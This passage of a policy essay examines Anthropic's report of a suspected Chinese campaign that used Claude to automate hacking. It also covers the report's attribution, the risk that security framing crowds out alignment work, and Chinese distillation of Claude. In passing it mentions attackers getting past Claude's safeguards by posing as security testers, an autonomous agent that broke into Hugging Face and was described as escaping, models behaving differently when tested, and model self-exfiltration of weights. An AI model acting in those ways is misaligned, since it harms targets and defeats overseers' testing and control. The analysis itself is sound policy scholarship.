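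He also gave the first public reasons for the attribution. He said the attackers had reached Claude through a sophisticated network built to hide their location, their targets matched known targets of the Chinese Communist Party, and they kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks and national holidays. This is the usual kind of evidence for attribution, but it varies in strength. Working hours suggest where the attackers were but are weak evidence of who paid them. The choice of targets is better evidence of a state's involvement. The network might be the best evidence, but outsiders cannot examine it.

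No outside body appears to have confirmed the attribution with its own evidence, although several have repeated it. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, lists the campaign under an actor with a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. Its *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* cites Anthropic's report as the source. *GTG-1002*, a page in the Malpedia catalogue run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, links no malware to the group. It describes an 18-month campaign, whereas Graham testified that Anthropic detected the attackers within two weeks of their first confirmed offensive activity. A legislator's aide who found these pages might think three organisations had investigated the campaign. The Chinese embassy in the US denied any involvement.

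The situation improved in September 2026, when Anthropic published indicators of compromise and the names of several malware families. It also described its attribution of a Russian-speaking espionage operator as consistent with public reporting that linked the operator to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russian foreign intelligence. Two months earlier, Microsoft had published its own account of one of the operator's methods, which involved taking over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices.

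This is the closest any state attribution in Anthropic's reports has come to outside confirmation. Microsoft's account supports the claim that someone was attacking people this way, and the public reporting supports the link to Russia. Neither can show how much Claude contributed, because that evidence is still in Anthropic's records. The new indicators also did not help confirm the November case, which Anthropic now describes as a "suspected state-sponsored campaign".

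### Whether the November report was accurate

The most doubtful part of the report is its depiction of an attack with almost no human involvement. The full report credits Claude with 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic's summary applies that figure to "the campaign", and Graham's oral testimony applies it to the work that had previously required humans. These are different quantities, and none of the descriptions makes clear whether the figure counts the effort of building the attack framework, which people did beforehand and which made the rest possible. Experts quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* stressed that attacks of this kind still need skilled humans. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, since a person can do a tenth of the tasks and supply most of the expertise.

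The summary also initially stated that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, an error Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Others then presented the campaign as more of an attack on the United States than Anthropic had. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) describes an autonomous attack "against the U.S. company", although nobody had attacked Anthropic. At the hearing, Graham twice explained that the attackers had not broken into the company. Michael Coates, a venture capitalist and former security chief, wrote in his testimony that the targets were "across the United States". Representative Seth Magaziner called the campaign the first AI-powered cyberattack "against our country", and Graham did not take up the point in his answer. Some of the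 victims may well have been American, but Anthropic had spoken of several countries, and Graham's written statement referred to foreign governments and global companies.

These exaggerations do not show that the campaign was invented. Anthropic told victims, authorities and rival laboratories about it, and Graham described it to Congress under oath. Many people could easily have exposed a fabrication. It also matters little that most of the intrusions failed, because a spy needs only a few to succeed.

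Later events have contradicted another view some critics held in 2025, that AI was too unwieldy for automated attacks. A security firm with no stake in Claude documented JadePuffer, the ransomware attack run largely by an AI agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hugging Face itself reported an intrusion "driven, end to end" by an autonomous agent. Newer models were surely more capable than the Claude of September 2025, so these cases do not verify Anthropic's figure, but they make its central claim easy to believe.

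### What the company chose to emphasise

The claim of selectivity is easier to support, because Anthropic itself says it publishes notable cases. In the November report, it generalised from one of them, writing that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, so it could offer this generalisation as a forecast but could not know whether it was true.

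Companies also select which facts to emphasize within a case. Anthropic described the attackers as highly sophisticated and well resourced, which they may have been. The same facts support an account less flattering to the company, in which the attackers used ordinary hacking tools, got past the safeguards partly by claiming to be security testers, and went undetected for up to two weeks. Magaziner came close to this account when he said that, to a layperson, a request to find vulnerabilities seemed like something the company ought to flag. But flagging such requests would also catch honest security testers, who make them too.

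Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, makes a similar argument about the Hugging Face incident. She accepts that it was real and that OpenAI did not stage it, but thinks OpenAI's apology "doubles as an advertisement" for a model so capable that it escaped. She uses historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to sell its products. She worries that the story of an overpowerful machine will lead lawmakers to fix the wrong problem with kill switches, instead of responding to the company's lowered guard with audits, liability and security standards for testing.

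Her argument also applies to the November report. An account centred on the Chinese attackers leads to chip controls and intelligence sharing, while one centred on weak safeguards leads to rules for Anthropic. The one difference is that the attackers were real adversaries, so the security framing was at least partly true. It would mislead only readers who heard nothing about the safeguards, and Anthropic did explain how the attackers got past them.

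### How Anthropic used the report

The report has a clear commercial use for Anthropic, which sells AI to security companies. In it, Anthropic asked why it should keep releasing models that spies could misuse, and answered that the same abilities made Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It also advised security teams to experiment with AI. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the Homeland Security committee, drew the same conclusion on television within about a week, arguing that the US should be "using AI…in our cyber defenses" because human effort alone would not be enough.

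The report also supported the company's position on chips. A well-known security researcher called the Grugq had asked why Chinese hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Graham argued in his written testimony that the attackers used an American model because export controls had kept China from training one as good, and that their use of it had allowed Anthropic to catch them. If the controls were relaxed, he said, China could build its own models and "we simply won't see the attacks coming". The argument is reasonable, but it is hard to see what would count against it, because it would treat Chinese spies using Claude as evidence that the controls work and their stopping as evidence that the controls need tightening.

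Even so, the report gave Anthropic a vivid example for a policy programme it already had. Clark (2025) had put chip controls first among his recommendations to Congress in June, five months before the report appeared. Tarun Chhabra put them first again in December, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. Graham's other requests, for government testing of models and better channels for sharing intelligence, either continued earlier positions or followed directly from the case.

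That programme only partly fits the theory of regulatory capture. Chip controls do restrict foreign competitors. But the transparency rules that Graham recommended would apply to the largest developers, including Anthropic, and would exempt the start-ups that Sacks wanted to protect. Graham's prepared statement did not ask for limits on open-weight models, which LeCun had specifically feared, although the argument over those models grew much fiercer in July 2026.

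A company can also use a threat to avoid regulation. At the same hearing, Magaziner asked what rules would ensure that AI products had adequate safeguards. Royal Hansen of Google, who had just described new malware that uses AI models while it runs, recommended Google's own voluntary security framework.

### Motive and evidence

Developers reply that silence about misuse would be worse. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it published the case to help industry, governments and researchers strengthen their defences, and in September 2026 it wrote of a "responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". Graham told Congress that it is hard to win "if we can't see the playing field". This argument has considerable merit. Before the reports, outsiders knew almost nothing about how spies and criminals used these models, and a company that hid such cases would deserve more suspicion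 than one that publicised them. Disclosure also has a downside for the company, since Anthropic had to admit that its product had helped to break into government agencies.

The reply justifies publishing, but not letting the publisher choose the cases. If silence is harmful, the cases Anthropic leaves out are also a loss. A legal duty to report serious incidents, which Klonick recommends for AI companies, would serve the same purpose and remove much of the suspicion.

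The opposite mistake is to treat a commercial motive as proof that a claim is false. Volexity sells security services, but The Stack's critics did not object to its report, because it gave defenders something they could check. LeCun also had an interest, since his employer had released some of the best-known open-weight models, but that does not make him wrong.

A company's motive matters when readers have to take its report on trust. The report is stronger evidence the less likely the company would be to publish it if it were false. A commercial interest makes a company more willing to publish a false report, and the risk of exposure makes it less willing. Inventing the November campaign would have carried a high risk of exposure, but exaggerating with words such as "unprecedented" or misstating the exact share of the work that Claude did would have carried almost no risk, so readers have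 the most reason to doubt those parts.

Showing that motive shapes which cases a company publishes would require seeing the cases it did not publish. An auditor could take the full list of operations that Anthropic disrupted, grade them by severity, and compare how often the company published cases from China with how often it published equally serious ones from friendly countries. The September 2026 report counts somewhat against a crude bias, since it includes a French advertising agency and a Kenyan influence campaign. A harder test would be whether the company has ever published a case that embarrassed a major customer or an American agency. If it has not, nobody outside the company can tell without the full list whether Anthropic left such cases out or never found any.

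Timing could also help test the charge. Anthropic published the November report about two months after it detected the campaign, and the committee's invitation followed 13 days later. A single case like this shows nothing, because an investigation takes time and Congress reacts to news. It would be stronger evidence if the company regularly published cases about China faster when a vote on chips was near. Internal messages about who chose the cases, and why, would be even better evidence. Anthropic filed its summary of the November report under "Policy", which suggests whom it hoped to reach but not how it chose the case.

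## Does security framing crowd out alignment or carry it into law?

An accurate misuse report with no commercial motive behind it could still draw lawmakers' attention away from alignment failure, or it could lead them to pass rules that also guard against such failure. People who worry about alignment disagree about which effect is stronger.

Much of the scholarship on this question starts from securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a problem becomes a security issue when someone with authority persuades an audience that it threatens the survival of something they value, such as the nation, whether or not the threat is real. Leaders can then use secrecy, emergency powers and other measures that ordinary politics would rule out.

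*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applied securitization theory to 25 American texts and found two ways of treating AI as a security issue. A threat-based text names an adversary, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. A risk-based text describes conditions that could lead to harm, often without an adversary, and recommends precautions such as monitoring and safety margins. Alignment failure fits easily into a risk-based text, but it fits into a threat-based one only if the writer casts the model as the adversary.

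One study labelled passages by theme and counted the labels. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.3% of the labels concerned regulation and 1.6% militarization. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, 3.3% concerned regulation and 10.7% militarization, and the report mentioned China 696 times. We would expect this pattern if talk of enemies displaced talk of rules. But Congress created the commission to study national security, so its mandate could explain both the report's focus on enemies and the measures it proposed. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) also points out that the theory behind this expectation explains how AI came onto the security agenda better than it explains what governments then do.

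### The argument that security framing crowds out alignment

The argument that security framing crowds out alignment has four premises: legislators have limited attention, focusing on an enemy encourages policies aimed at that enemy, talk of a race makes slowing down look like surrender, and secrecy keeps out independent researchers.

Legislators have limited time, and an issue that involves a foreign adversary tends to get more of it. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, says in the same article that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

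Sacks's remark also supports the opposite conclusion. If mentioning China helps get anything through Congress, it could help pass a rule on alignment testing. In his testimony about Chinese hackers, Logan Graham also asked for government testing of models. Crowding out is more likely where a resource is fixed, such as time for votes or the small number of government staff who can examine a frontier model. A tester who spends a month checking what information about pathogens a Chinese model can provide cannot use that time to look for deception in an American one.

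Framing misuse as a threat from an enemy also affects which remedies seem natural. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo describes how concern in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general shifted to China in particular. This led to the export controls of October 2022. The controls left American developers free to train and release what they liked, whereas a rule against misuse in general would have placed duties on them.

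Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reply that a measure a government adopts for its own security can protect everyone. If a government fears that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons, it might require developers to limit their models' abilities in biology, and people in every country would be safer. They also cite the precedent of states that gave up their biological weapons programmes because of national security calculations and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Something similar could happen with loss of control over AI, which endangers the country where it starts as much as any other. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) found that technical experts and policymakers in both countries had already acknowledged extreme risks from advanced AI.

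This reply works when officials see the technology as the danger. If they see a rival as the danger, the obvious remedy is to stay ahead of the rival, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that this could leave humanity less safe. They cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who examined past attempts to treat a problem as a threat to all of humanity and concluded that the attempts failed mainly because great powers put their own power and security first.

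### What race rhetoric has done

The premise about racing has the largest literature. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both a real race and mere talk of one could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain why. Building a powerful system is faster and easier without regard for its safety, so competitors who care most about being first will have less time for alignment research and will move people and money away from it.

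Ó hÉigeartaigh now argues that the race between the US and China is largely a fiction that American companies and officials created and promoted. Transformer, whose article draws on a paper he co-wrote, reports that China's main plan for AI does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. And Anthropic's case requires only that an authoritarian government could soon have models nearly as good as the best American ones, whether or not China is racing.

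Whether or not the race with China is real, companies have often used it to oppose regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that removing safety rules will make a country secure by helping it dominate AI. It gives the example of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 after supporters warned that the US would otherwise lose to China.

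These campaigns have had mixed results. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but said he objected because it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The Senate removed the ban on state laws. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, even though opponents could make the same argument about China. The law requires large developers to disclose how they handle safety.

The Biden administration is an even better counterexample. Its officials thought constantly about keeping China from reaching AGI first, according to Transformer, and they restricted chip exports for that reason. Yet Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report their training and their test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. David Sacks defended the decision by saying the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking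 whether China would do the same".

A government that believes it is in an AI race can still regulate AI safety. But that belief gives opponents of regulation an argument, which is probably most effective with officials who already dislike regulation.

### Secrecy and independent research

Rendall and colleagues also argue that racing promotes secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public and to work with China on safety research. For example, CyberScoop's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026) reports that the administration's latest agreement with developers on pre-release testing is not public. If government testers found that a model had deceived them, independent researchers might never learn of it.

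One reply is that companies already keep most of the evidence to themselves for commercial reasons. A government tester with a security clearance is at least one more outsider, and may see things that a company would never publish. This is a good reply for misuse, where testers mainly need to find a dangerous ability and block it. It is weaker for alignment, because researchers still disagree about what would show that a model has a hidden goal. They need to repeat one another's experiments, which they cannot do when the results are classified.

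### What happened to the renamed institutes

In 2025, Britain and the United States each removed the word "safety" from the name of the government body that tests frontier models. If security framing crowds out alignment, we would expect these bodies to have done less alignment work afterwards.

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had listed loss of control among its concerns since its launch in November 2023, and its work on that risk grew after the renaming. It published a research agenda for its alignment team in May 2025, and in July it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that began with £15 million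 for research. By 2026 it was running tests in which AI agents exceeded their instructions.

In Britain, then, work on bias lost priority but work on alignment did not. This doesn't prove that the new name helped alignment research, because models were improving quickly and the institute might have expanded that research under any name.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign models. The institute had published little alignment work that this change could displace, and much of its published work was already about such risks. Its draft guidance of July 2024 dealt with misuse. Its joint tests with the British institute later that year mainly measured what Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and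 OpenAI's o1 could do in biology, hacking and software development.

Anthropic's *2028* paper cites a CAISI finding about misuse. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The finding is useful, but it doesn't show whether any of the models would act against the wishes of an honest user.

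The American case is also a poor test because so much else changed. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration's cost-cutting office tried to dismiss all probationary federal employees in early 2025, including most of the government's AI staff. That had nothing to do with foreign threats. The new name also contains "innovation" instead of "security", which suggests that the administration mainly wanted lighter regulation. The British case is therefore more informative. It counts against the strongest version of the argument, that a security mandate is enough to push alignment out, because it shows that a government that wants alignment research can fund it under a security heading.

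### The argument that security framing carries alignment into law

The opposing argument has three premises: visible harm prompts legislators to act, the tools for dealing with misuse also work against alignment failure, and a lead over rivals allows more time for safety work.

Governments already have agencies, budgets and laws for dealing with hackers and biological weapons, but much less for dealing with a model that pursues the wrong goal. Supporters of this argument therefore want to present alignment failure as one more threat to national security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, does this by discussing loss of control alongside terrorism and competition between states. Wang's example shows that the same person can both urge a country to win the AI race and worry about losing control of AI. In January 2025, as chief executive of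 the data company Scale AI, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) offers a more detailed proposal. Ortega, who works at Apollo Research, compares frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and dangerous research in the life sciences. A developer would have to prepare a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system. It would also have to report incidents to a government agency, which would help revise the developer's safety and security procedures. The proposal covers both cyberattacks by malicious people and loss of control of autonomous systems, so the agency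 could act without first finding an adversary.

In 2026, visible harm apparently moved the US government towards a private arrangement with AI companies instead of a law. After American companies' models had broken into real systems, Trump dismissed worries that AI would "kill us" and wrote that he would not stifle an industry in which the US led China, according to CyberScoop. An executive order earlier in the year had set up voluntary testing, but only after supporters of the industry had delayed it and changed it so that government reviews would not hold up releases. This looks like crowding out, but events soon led the administration to make the further, non-public agreement on pre-release testing.

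Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that lawsuits could force companies to improve their security, and opposed exempting them from liability. His approach could cover alignment failure too, since the victim of a runaway agent could sue without showing that a hostile state was involved. But lawsuits come after the damage, and no court could compensate people for a permanent loss of control.

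Even if harm eventually produces laws, it may do so too slowly. In January 2026, Dario Amodei proposed addressing loss of control with transparency laws first, to give policymakers the evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that California passed SB 53 almost three years after ChatGPT's release, while Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years. The objection applies at least as strongly to the hope that laws against misuse will lead to laws on alignment, because that would take two rounds of legislation.

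### Which tools deal with both problems

The claim that the tools overlap is easier to test, because each tool works in a fairly well-understood way. Seven of them come up repeatedly in the debate:

| Tool | Reduces | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Mainly misuse | They limit how many powerful models a hostile state can train and run. They may delay a badly aligned model abroad but do nothing about one at home. |
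| Distillation penalties | Mainly misuse | They discourage copies that lack the original's safeguards. The original model stays as it was. |
| Customer identity checks | Misuse | They tell a provider who is making a request. A misaligned model can cause harm while working for a verified, honest customer. |
| Weight security (protecting a model's parameters from theft) | Both, if it also guards against the model | It keeps a model from spies and criminals. It can also stop a model from copying itself out of the developer's control. |
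| Pre-release testing | Both, if it covers behaviour | Tests of ability show how much damage a model could do in anyone's hands. Finding alignment failure also requires tests of what the model does unprompted. |
| Incident reporting | Both, if no adversary is required | Reports help others to prevent a repeat, whoever or whatever caused the harm. |
| Limits on automated AI research | Mainly alignment failure | They keep people involved while models build their successors. They also delay abilities that criminals and spies could misuse. |

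The overlap between security and alignment is largest for weight security, testing and incident reporting, but in each case it depends on how legislators write the rule. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use weight security as an example of a measure with wider benefits. The US government might require it to stop China from copying American models, and it would also keep those models from terrorists. To reduce alignment failure as well, a developer would have to protect the weights from the model itself, for instance by restricting its access to the systems that store them. A rule written only with foreign hackers in mind might not require this.

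An examiner can measure whether a model is able to write an exploit without learning whether it would use one against its developer. Rendall and colleagues add that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. This makes alignment tests harder to trust than ability tests, and a law that required only ability tests would miss much of the alignment problem. The same concern applies to any law based on Anthropic's June 2026 testing proposal.

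An incident-reporting law that defined an incident as malicious use would not require a company to report an agent that deleted a customer's data on its own.

Limits on automated research fit the security framing worst. They would restrict American companies directly, and because those companies are ahead, opponents can easily call the limits a gift to China. Chip controls are easy to defend as a response to an adversary, but they do little about alignment failure at home. The framing therefore helps most with the tools that matter least for alignment, except for the three that can serve both security and alignment.

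### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Anthropic argues that chip controls help with alignment indirectly. It writes in *2028* that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A longer lead would ease both pressures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that the US could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to do more alignment work at the critical time.

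A simple model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which Rendall and colleagues cite, supports the basic idea. Teams differ in capability, and each chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. Each team's enmity towards the others, *e*, also ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the result is safe, and at 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

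Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up will stay behind as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means that the leader can afford safety of up to

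*s* = Δ / *e*

with a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.2, a fifth of what complete safety would cost. With the greatest possible enmity, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is half as great, the same lead pays for a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

So a longer lead does make the world safer in this model, as Anthropic says, but if the lead and the enmity both double, the risk stays the same. This is a problem for any strategy that builds support for a lead by persuading people that a rival's victory would be intolerable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes more recent modelling that also found closely matched competitors to be especially dangerous. The same modelling found that investment in safety can increase the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy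 immature systems sooner.

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which the leader uses its entire lead for safety because it has no other use for it. Real companies and governments could use a lead to win customers, build weapons or get further ahead. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing. Anthropic says this gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but it does not describe anyone slowing down. If developers were using much of the lead for safety, it would probably shrink or at least grow more slowly.

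None of the policies Anthropic requests in the paper would commit a company or the government to using the lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues raise a similar objection against Aschenbrenner, who seemed to assume that Washington would treat international safety rules as an important goal. They note that the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for alignment.

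A lead over China would also do nothing about competition within the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies. If that view is right, OpenAI could be two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory and still feel pressure to release a model early because Google was a few weeks behind. Only an agreement among the American companies, or a law binding them all, would remove that pressure.

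The Manhattan Project also gives some reason for doubt. It began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944, Allied investigators learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued at full speed. Officials who have spent years thinking of a technology as a race may not recognise when it is safe to slow down, or may have found other reasons to continue.

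The lead may also be smaller than the argument assumes. Abiri writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those figures predate the models of 2026, and Anthropic would answer that better enforcement could widen the gap again. But if leads disappear within months, the leader would have to decide very quickly to use its lead for safety. It would also have to know how large the lead was, and Anthropic calls current estimates "necessarily uncertain".

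A real commitment to caution would have to state in advance the conditions under which developers must slow down, bind all the leading American companies, and let someone outside those companies decide when the conditions had been met. The speed limit in Amodei's November 2026 proposals comes closest, but he proposed it six months after Anthropic asked for the policies that would create the American lead. Without such a commitment, the lead makes caution easier for American developers but does not require it.

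### What each argument predicts

Companies' policy requests should differ depending on which argument is right. If security framing crowds out alignment, most of the detailed requests in filings that cite hostile states should concern chips, distillation and government purchases, while alignment appears in general statements of concern. Requests for testing should cover biological and cyber abilities but not deception or resistance to shutdown. If the framing carries alignment into law, the same filings should contain specific requests about model behaviour, and legislators should include those requests in bills. A request for alignment rules in a separate document would be weaker evidence, because it would show only that the company cared about both problems.

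The important evidence about government partnerships is how agencies use their access. If security framing crowds out alignment, they should use it to measure dangerous abilities, examine Chinese models and obtain AI for their own work, and keep the results secret. If the opposing argument is right, testers who first got access because of spies or weapons should go on to study alignment, and independent researchers should be able to check at least some of their findings. Britain's institute has moved in this second direction, but its alignment research began before its change of name, so the shift does not establish that the security mandate was responsible.

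Incidents without an attacker should be the best test of the two arguments, because nobody can blame a foreign government for them. If crowding out is the stronger effect, officials will treat such an incident as an ordinary cybersecurity failure, or cite China as a reason not to regulate. If the security framing helps alignment, they will extend tools built for misuse, such as reporting duties and pre-release tests, to cover what models do by themselves. A new alignment rule that followed an incident but did not build on existing security laws or agencies would show that legislators had acted because of the incident, but it would not be evidence that the security framing had helped.

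## Export controls and the disclosures of Chinese distillation

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each warned that other developers were using its models' outputs to train their own. Anthropic also presented its findings as an argument for export controls on chips. This link matters because chip controls come first among Anthropic's requests, and outsiders can at least partly test the figures in the disclosures.

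### Three disclosures after the H200 decision

The US government had recently loosened the controls. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences, had until then presumed that it would refuse a licence for the H200. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect by replacing that presumption with a case-by-case review of licence applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's leading chips, according to the Taipei Times.

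The administration defended the sales with the same national-security framing that Anthropic used to oppose them. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) states that the purpose of allowing the sales is "to strengthen national security".

On 12 February, about a month after the rule, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to get round OpenAI's defences. The committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, said the same day that this was "part of the CCP's playbook: steal, copy, and kill". The Google Threat Intelligence Group also published a report on distillation that day. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million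 exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

The Taipei Times reports that soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI began raising the problem of distillation privately and opened an investigation with Microsoft. The complaint therefore predates the H200 decision, although the decision may have affected when the companies went public.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had a commercial reason to complain about distillation. DeepSeek and many other Chinese developers charge no subscription, so a cheap model trained on Claude's answers competes with Claude. Both companies restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. Treating a breach of those terms as a security threat gives the government a reason to help enforce them.

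### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's figures come from the February post, a letter to two senators dated 10 June and the September misuse report.

| Disclosure | Laboratory | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Not given |
| February | Moonshot AI | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Not given |
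| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| September | Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| September | Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
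| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| September | SenseTime and MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Adding these rows together would be misleading, because Alibaba's two periods overlap and several of the others cover only a few weeks. Laboratories also used some exchanges to grade other models' work or to help write their software, rather than as training examples. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers its answers. One of those customers, who Anthropic believes is linked to China's army, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person.

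The two Alibaba figures suggest either that Alibaba sped up sharply after Anthropic wrote to the Senate or that Anthropic later found traffic it had missed. The count in the June letter averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges must have come after 5 June, at about 2.2 million a day. The same uncertainty applies to DeepSeek, whose count for two weeks in July was 80 times its entire count in February.

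None of the laboratories appears to have answered the figures in detail. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. It did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times either, Chen and Zhang reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). They quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic also accused less than three months later. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

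### From distillation to chip controls

The February post argues from these findings to chip policy in four steps:

1. Chinese laboratories distil Claude covertly and at scale.
2. Their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on the abilities they extract.
3. Extraction at scale requires advanced chips.
4. Chip controls therefore limit distillation as well as ordinary training, which makes the case for them stronger.

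Anthropic was answering critics who saw the progress of Chinese models as evidence that laboratories could innovate their way round the controls.

The disclosures are good evidence that Chinese laboratories distil Claude. Anthropic traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot inspect these records, but other sources support the general claim. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. The review found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. The documents confirm that the practice is common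 in China, but not that any laboratory used fraudulent accounts or that Anthropic's counts are right.

The disclosures alone cannot establish the other steps, because Anthropic can see which answers a laboratory collected but not how many chips the laboratory used or how much the answers improved its model.

### How much data the exchanges contain

The number of exchanges gives a rough idea of what distillation could have contributed. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, which he wrote in response to the February post. Multiplying by that range gives:

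- for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens
- for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens

Mahmood told Congress in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026) that frontier models train on trillions of tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would amount to between 0.01% and 0.025% of a corpus that size, and Alibaba's to between 10% and 26%.

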